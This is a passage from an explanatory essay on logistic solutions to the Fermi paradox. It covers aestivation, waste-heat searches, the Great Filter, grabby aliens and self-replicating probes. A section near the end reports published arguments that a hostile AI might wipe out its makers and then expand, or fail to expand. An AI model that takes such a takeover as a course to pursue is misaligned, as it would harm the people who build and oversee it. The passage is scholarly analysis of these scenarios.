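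In practice, the gain would be much smaller. Near 10^-30 K, a civilization as large as a supercluster of galaxies would have to pause for 10^17 years after each erasure to get rid of the heat. Sandberg and colleagues consider 10^-8 K more realistic, which reduces the gain to a factor of about 270 million but still leaves a strong reason to wait.

They list six assumptions:

1. Some civilizations mature much earlier than humanity.
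2. They can expand over large volumes and control what is there.
3. They have solved their coordination problems.
4. They can defend their territory against other civilizations.
5. At least some mature civilizations aestivate.
6. Aestivation is largely invisible.

Unlike most logistic solutions, this one allows civilizations to expand. They spread early, secure their resources and then shut down. Sandberg and colleagues do not think dormant civilizations that stayed at home would explain the paradox, because we would still see any civilizations that did not wait. They also concede that one unusual civilization anywhere could undermine an explanation that relies on all of them behaving alike.

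Sandberg and colleagues answer that a civilization sleeping for a trillion years must protect its resources, so it would leave machines behind to stop others from wasting them, for instance by banning large-scale colonization with self-replicating probes. One civilization could then keep a huge region quiet, which largely meets the non-exclusivity objection. But the machines would need to watch young civilizations like ours, so Sandberg and colleagues place their hypothesis among the solutions in which aliens are already here. This makes it closely related to the zoo hypothesis, which Ćirković classes as solipsist.

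The hypothesis also predicts visible efforts to prevent waste. Sleepers could leave ordinary stars shining, because stars convert only about 0.07 percent of their mass into radiation. They would gain more by stopping gas from escaping into intergalactic space, or by gathering distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach. Some civilizations might also prevent galaxies from colliding, since collisions scatter dark matter. Moving a galaxy over a billion years would give off as much light as 5 × 10^14 Suns, and nobody has seen anything like it. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that any sleepers near us must place little value on such extra mass, or on keeping distant regions in contact. The hypothesis can therefore be tested, but failing to find one of these activities rules out only sleepers with particular goals.

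### Why waiting may gain nothing

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that the hypothesis gets the thermodynamics wrong. In their view, Sandberg and colleagues implicitly assume that the entropy from erased bits has to go into the background radiation, when it can go into any system that is not yet at maximum entropy. The universe has many such systems, and each erased bit adds one bit of entropy to them, whatever the temperature of the background radiation.

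Their simplest case has two bodies at different temperatures. For example, two identical blocks might be at 400 K and 100 K, each needing 1,000 joules to warm by one degree. If they touch, heat flows until both are at 250 K, and their total entropy rises by about 446 joules per kelvin without any useful work being done. If an ideal heat engine between them instead powers a machine that erases bits and passes the heat to the colder block, the blocks reach the same temperature with the same increase in entropy. But this time the entropy has come from the memory, and the machine has erased about 5 × 10^25 bits. This number doesn't depend on the temperature of the sky, so waiting a trillion years for it to cool would not allow more bits to be erased.

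Waiting does help once such differences have run out. If everything a civilization owns is at 300 K, only the sky is colder. By the formula in the comment, the civilization could then erase about 106 times as many bits with the sky at 0.03 K as with the sky at 3 K. Even then, it could put off the wait by enclosing some of the background radiation in a container and using that as a new cold body. Bennett and colleagues conclude that sleeping pays off only after a civilization has taken control of and used up all the matter it can reach. Our universe, with its hot stars and cold planets, is far from that state.

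Sandberg confirmed to the critics that they had summarised the argument fairly, but he and his co-authors do not appear to have published a reply. Bennett and colleagues admit that their model is crude, since it treats the background radiation as an unlimited heat sink, an assumption that may fail in the far future. Still, their rebuttal leaves a reason to sleep only at the end of a civilization's active life, which doesn't explain why we see no activity now. It even makes the paradox worse, because it implies that civilizations have an extra incentive to take control of as much matter as possible.

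The same reasoning weakens Living on the Rim, which Bennett and colleagues do not discuss. Erasing information using local temperature differences is equally efficient anywhere in the Galaxy. Only a civilization that uses the sky as its heat sink would gain from moving to the rim.

Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, propose an idea related to aestivation, in which civilizations stay awake while time passes quickly outside. They would live in ships moving close to the speed of light or in orbits near a giant black hole, where clocks run slow compared with ours, so that people could cross the Galaxy without outliving those they leave behind. If their time ran 10,000 times slower than ours, expeditions sent once a year by their clocks would reach us only once every 10,000 years, but that would still be 170,000 visits over a head start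 of 1.7 billion years. Reiss and Feng themselves put more weight on the risk that even small objects could destroy such fast ships, which would give their owners good reason to hide.

### Searches for waste heat

Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala, has made the largest recent searches for Dyson spheres. In 2022 Matías Suazo and colleagues examined about 270,000 stars within 100 parsecs (330 light years) and found that fewer than about 1 in 50,000 could have a 90 percent complete Dyson sphere at around 300 K. The limits are much weaker for less complete spheres, because dust, especially around young stars, produces a similar excess of infrared light.

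Two years later the project searched about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs (about 1,000 light years) for partial spheres. It found seven candidates, all red dwarfs, labelled A to G. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in another *Project Hephaistos* paper, added three with weaker signals, H to J. They found that the stars look like ordinary red dwarfs and show no signs of the youth that would explain a thick disc of dust. The review *The Search for Technosignatures* (May 2026) still described the original seven as deserving further analysis.

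Follow-up studies have weakened the case for the candidates. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, observed D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope and in both cases found a distant galaxy about one arcsecond from the star. These galaxies produce the excess that had been attributed to the stars. The infrared satellite WISE, which supplied the original data, cannot separate objects that close together. Radio observations had already traced the excess of G to a background galaxy. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, found significant contamination in B and C, suggestive evidence of it in A, and marginal evidence in F, H and J.

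Candidate I remains, and Ren and colleagues found no obvious sign of contamination for it. They had found none for candidate D either, but the Webb telescope then showed a galaxy there. Candidate I is therefore also unpromising, although nobody has ruled it out.

Searches of whole galaxies test for Type III civilizations. In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues published a survey of about 100,000 galaxies observed with WISE. None had a civilization that turned more than 85 percent of its galaxy's starlight into mid-infrared heat, and only 50 were bright enough in the infrared for the share to be above 50 percent. Dusty galaxies forming many stars look much like galaxies with such civilizations. The survey fits Ćirković's view that galactic empires are rare or absent, but it could easily have missed an empire that used a few percent of its galaxy's starlight.

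Among the logistic hypotheses, these results count most against a Red Empire that builds large collectors, because the 5 million stars included many nearby red dwarfs. They also count against Persistence if the gaps are only tens of light years wide and the colonies around us use much of their stars' light. If the gaps are about 3,300 light years wide, the whole search volume could lie inside the gap around us. The results count less against Sustainability and Galactic Stomach Ache, since neither requires civilizations to use much energy.

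Searches for waste heat largely cannot test the other four. Searches for excess heat from visible stars would miss a Brown Empire, which lives around objects too dim to be included in those samples, and Eternal Wanderers, who have no star. Civilizations on the rim would be more than 20,000 light years away, and their waste heat could be too cold for WISE, whose longest wavelength is 22 micrometres. Even the 72 K shell would emit most strongly at about 40 micrometres. The Great Old Ones would give off almost no heat until they wake.

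## Consequences for the Great Filter, grabby aliens and expansion by AI

Several arguments about humanity's future use our failure to detect other civilizations as a premise. They also depend on the assumptions that civilizations able to expand will do so and that we would notice if they did. Under a logistic solution, one of these assumptions is false, so the failure to detect anyone has different implications.

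### The Great Filter

In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilization that fills the universe: the right kind of star system, reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, animals with tools and big brains, our own stage, and a "colonization explosion". Nothing among the billion trillion stars in our past light cone seems to have completed all nine, so at least one step must be much less likely than it looks. Hanson calls whatever makes the whole path so improbable the Great Filter.

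Hanson asks how much of the filter we have already passed. If the steps in our biological past were hard, we have been very lucky and may have a long future. If they were easy, most of the filter must still lie ahead. Hanson therefore regards evidence of extraterrestrial life as bad news. Ćirković similarly writes in his 2009 review that the correct answer to the paradox is certain to tell us something about humanity's future. If we are a typical civilization, as Copernicanism suggests, whatever has silenced the others will probably silence us too.

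A filter ahead of us need not mean extinction if it is a logistic limit. Such a limit acts only on the ninth step, expansion, and a civilization that fails to expand can still live for a very long time. Hanson considers the case in which travel between the stars is effectively impossible even for tiny intelligent machines. We would then have a good chance of surviving but little prospect of leaving the Solar System at any substantial speed. He thinks it more likely that biology explains most of the filter.

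An example with invented numbers shows how much the distinction matters. Suppose that, after observing the silence, someone assigns a probability of 0.6 to an early filter, 0.2 to late extinction and 0.2 to a logistic limit. Astronomers then find that life is common, which is 20 times as likely under either of the last two as under an early filter. The weights become 0.6, 4 and 4, and dividing by their total of 8.6 gives 0.07 for an early filter and 0.47 each for extinction and a logistic limit. Someone who had left out the logistic option, and so started with 0.75 for an early filter and 0.25 for extinction, would put extinction at 0.87.

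The discovery is equally likely under extinction and under a logistic limit, so it cannot change the ratio between their probabilities. The result is reassuring only because the logistic limit starts with a probability of 0.2, which is generous given how poorly most of the eight hypotheses withstand criticism. If it starts at 0.02 instead, and the rest is split three to one as before, the final probability of extinction is 0.81. A signal from a living civilization millions of years old would distinguish the two more clearly, because it would fit a logistic limit much better than near-universal early extinction. It would still be bad news for anyone hoping that humans will settle the Galaxy.

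Some logistic hypotheses are not reassuring about our future. Galactic Stomach Ache describes a decline, and a species that spends its resources on caring for its sick may not survive in a condition we would want. Sustainability is reassuring only if civilizations slow down before they collapse.

### Grabby aliens

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, distinguish loud civilizations, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy, from quiet ones, which fail to do at least one of these things. They call the loud civilizations in their model "grabby". The chance that one has arisen in a given galaxy-sized region by time t is

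(t/k)^n

unless another has already taken the region. Each then expands at speed s until it meets a neighbour. The model has only these three parameters, and the paper estimates all of them from data:

- n reflects the number of hard steps in evolution, meaning steps that would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The timing of events in Earth's history suggests a value of about 6, with a plausible range of 3 to 12.
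- k sets how often grabby civilizations arise. Hanson and colleagues estimate it by treating our own date as a typical one for the birth of such a civilization.
- s must be high, probably more than half the speed of light. If grabby civilizations expanded slowly, we would probably see their territories, most of which would look much larger than the full Moon. Fast ones arrive soon after their light does, so few observers ever see them coming.

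The model is attractive mainly because it explains why we appeared so early. If life needs n hard steps, the chance that a planet completes them within its habitable lifetime T grows as T^n. With n = 6, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to produce advanced life. About 95 percent of stars outlast the Sun, some lasting two thousand times as long, so most advanced life should arise around small stars in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 percent of it should appear after today, unless n is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

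Grabby civilizations would set a deadline for others to evolve under an empty sky, because they would eventually fill the universe. Any civilization that sees an empty sky must therefore be early. By the paper's estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and we could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

The model also links our prospects to the number of our neighbours. Suppose one in R quiet civilizations becomes grabby and the quiet ones last a million years. With n = 6, R must exceed ten thousand for us to expect even one other civilization to have ever existed in our Galaxy, and ten million for us to expect one to be active there now. Our own chance of becoming grabby is also 1/R, so anyone who thinks humans have a decent chance of settling the universe should expect SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, to find nothing in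 the near future.

If a logistic limit bound every civilization, there would be no loud civilizations and so no deadline set by them. Our early arrival would then need another explanation, such as planets around small stars being unfit for life. The limits on habitability would have to be very strict for this to work. Even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years, we would be among the earliest 11 percent of civilizations at n = 6. Our early arrival is therefore some evidence against a universal limit, if we should expect to be typical of all civilizations that ever exist.

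A limit with rare exceptions is much easier to reconcile with the model, because it only makes loud civilizations rarer, and a few are enough to set the deadline. If R were ten million, about a thousand quiet civilizations would have existed in our Galaxy so far, and the chance that any of them had become grabby would be about 1 in 10,000. The Galaxy would be quiet even while grabby civilizations were filling the universe. But the limit would have to stop all but one civilization in ten million, and a preference for cold places or dim stars seems unlikely to do that.

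Persistence also conflicts with the grabby aliens model because it allows newcomers to arise in gaps inside settled territory and see no sign of the settlers. Even loud civilizations would then not set a deadline for others to arise.

### Selection at the frontier

Most logistic limits are incentives that a civilization could ignore, and Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, gives a reason to expect that those who ignore them will win. In his model, colonists send out "seeds" that land at oases such as stars, grow there and launch more seeds. Whoever arrives first keeps the oasis. If x is the length of a hop and T the time from one landing to the next, colonists at the very front must use the strategy that maximizes

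x/T

while leaving on average at least one surviving successor per colony. Slower lineages fall behind and find the best places occupied. After enough generations, the fastest colonists dominate the frontier, whatever the founders wanted. The argument requires colonies to differ in their values and to be free to act on them.

This is a particular difficulty for Red Empire. Colonists at the front may well pick only their favourite kind of star, but Hanson finds that as those stars fill up, the colonists behind try more and more kinds. Some of them would therefore soon want the Sun, unless it could not support fast enough growth for any of them.

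The same model could also explain the silence. Colonists left behind hurry to catch up and ignore resources that take too long to exploit. A wave could have passed us long ago and left lone untouched systems in a large quiet region. If so, we should see a wall of activity at some distance and perhaps find debris nearby. Hanson admits that slower waves of colonists with other preferences might follow and use what the first wave left, a possibility his model does not cover.

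The best reply to the selection argument is that selection needs many generations. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, point out that a civilization could send probes directly to distant galaxies, with at most two colonization steps between the original culture and any of its colonies. Values would have little chance to drift, and the founders could impose a restrained policy everywhere. This helps the Great Old Ones hypothesis, in which a civilization expands first and then keeps its territory quiet, but not hypotheses in which civilizations never set out, because dissidents could still expand.

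### Probes to other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg mainly argue that a civilization able to settle other stars could also reach other galaxies with little extra effort. They imagine machines taking Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors. The machines start with one square kilometre of panels, each new collector powers more mining, and the job takes 31 years. Fixed launchers then accelerate the probes, which carry fuel only for braking. Each probe delivers a 30-gram replicator, a device that can build copies of itself and larger machines.

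| Braking by | Speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass | Galaxies in reach | Energy for all launches | Time to collect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 1.1 × 10^29 J | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 1.4 × 10^30 J | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 5.3 × 10^29 J | 2.3 hours |

These times hold if the swarm converts a third of the Sun's output and the launchers waste half of that. A 500-tonne replicator, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as an upper bound, would raise them to between about 900 and 11,400 years.

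At half the speed of light, probes launched two billion years ago from any of 2.6 million galaxies could have reached us by now. If each of those galaxies had produced just one capable civilization by then, a logistic limit would have to fail less than once in 3.7 million cases for there to be even odds that none of them had launched probes. Limits that depend on the layout of our own Galaxy look like weak explanations on this scale. A physical barrier to long-distance travel would explain the absence of probes much better because it would be the same everywhere.

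Armstrong and Sandberg know of no such barrier, but they name intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency as the two weakest points of their design. They think ten times as many large dust grains would make it hard to leave our local group of galaxies. By their formula, this increase would raise the number of probes needed for the most distant targets at 99 percent of light speed from about 31 per galaxy to about 7 × 10^14. At half the speed of light, the number would rise only from below 2 to at most about a thousand, so dust alone is unlikely to prevent expansion.

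### Hostile AI as an explanation of the silence

The astronomer Michael Garrett proposed in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) that AI may be the Great Filter. On this view, AI develops so quickly that it destroys or destabilizes civilizations before they are securely established on more than one planet.

Hanson had already raised the standard objection briefly in a blog post, writing that the disaster that silences civilizations can't be a hostile AI, "because that should be visible". Gregory Lewis made this into a full argument in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015). An AI that wipes out its makers to pursue its own goals is itself expanding, lasting life. If many civilizations had ended this way, we would see their AIs spreading, or the AIs would have wiped us out too. Lewis infers that the more confident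 we are that the filter lies ahead, the less we should think that expanding AI is the main danger, and vice versa. Armstrong stated the choice in the title of a post, *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*.

The objection works only if a hostile AI would expand and we would notice. But such an AI might not expand. *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* suggests that many such systems could be unstable, for instance because their goals contradict each other, and might break down. In the discussion of an earlier version of Lewis's essay, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, one reader pointed out that an AI might have goals that require few resources. Another suggested that the smallest self-sustaining industry could be too heavy for a starship to carry, which would be a logistic limit.

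Readers of the essay also proposed that an AI might expand too fast for us to see it. If the front of its expansion crossed the Galaxy at 99.9 percent of the speed of light, it would reach us only 100 years after the first light from it. But as others replied, speed cannot explain why no front has reached us already, since many planets are billions of years older than ours.

A general limit on expansion would defeat the objection completely. Hostile AI could then have replaced its makers on every inhabited planet without changing what we see in the sky. This also makes the worked example above less reassuring, because part of the 0.47 for a logistic limit could belong to worlds where the machines survived and their makers did not. If expansion is impossible, the silence is not evidence that civilizations die or that they survive their own AI.

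### Quiet expansion by machines

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that AI would keep civilizations at home because rational machines would see no point in an expansion driven by prestige or romance. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Sergey Ivliev replies that rationality depends on goals, and that almost any civilization that values its survival has reason to keep backups elsewhere.

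Launching such backups would take little energy. A 10 kg probe moving at 1 percent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10^13 joules, about what a square kilometre of collectors near the Earth receives from the Sun in nine hours. One launch a year would be enough to send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years in 10,000 years. Ivliev concludes that some expansion is close to inevitable once a civilization has AI-run industry in space, but that it would be hard to see. The probes would be small and mostly dormant, replicate only within limits, and leave planets with life alone.

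The low energy requirement supports the first conclusion much better than the second. The energy needed to send a probe doesn't determine what the probe does when it arrives. Armstrong and Sandberg's replicators weigh only 30 grams but could start building a swarm of collectors around a star, so low visibility has to come from restraint. Ivliev rejects the idea that all civilizations stay at home, on the grounds that a small minority with other values would be enough to break the pattern. The same objection applies to the idea that all of them expand discreetly, and probes that take little energy to send make it easier for the minority to act. Central control would also be difficult, since an order to stop takes a century to reach a probe 100 light years away.

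Ivliev's preferred explanation for the silence is that no old civilization of this kind arose within reach, rather than that such civilizations are hard to see. He accepts that if even one had existed, we should expect its artefacts in the Solar System or nearby. His explanation puts the filter before AI-run space industry, so his proposal is a Great Filter argument that also makes a prediction about small artefacts. The hypothesis that discreet probes are already here remains open.

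### What capable machines would change

Some of the eight logistic hypotheses would be more plausible than others if civilizations could build machines that travel between stars and copy themselves. The sorting below is inferred from the arguments above, not taken from the literature.

- **Machines would remove the limit** in Galactic Stomach Ache, because they do not fall ill from an easy life. They would also largely remove it in Persistence. With 10,000 stars in range instead of five, Landis's threshold for endless expansion falls from 1/4 to roughly 1/10,000, and the Aurora effect would matter less.
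- **Machines would leave the limit in place** in Sustainability, since the ceiling on exponential growth applies to machines too, though it still permits steady expansion. Red Empire, Brown Empire and Eternal Wanderers depend on preferences that machines could share, though cheap probes would make exceptions more likely.
- **The hypothesis presupposes machines** in Living on the Rim and Great Old Ones, both of which start from postbiological civilizations.

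If humans build such machines and can send them to other stars, Galactic Stomach Ache and Persistence will lose most of their remaining appeal. Living on the Rim and Great Old Ones will become slightly more appealing, because one of their premises will have proved possible, but the thermodynamic objections to them will remain as strong as before.
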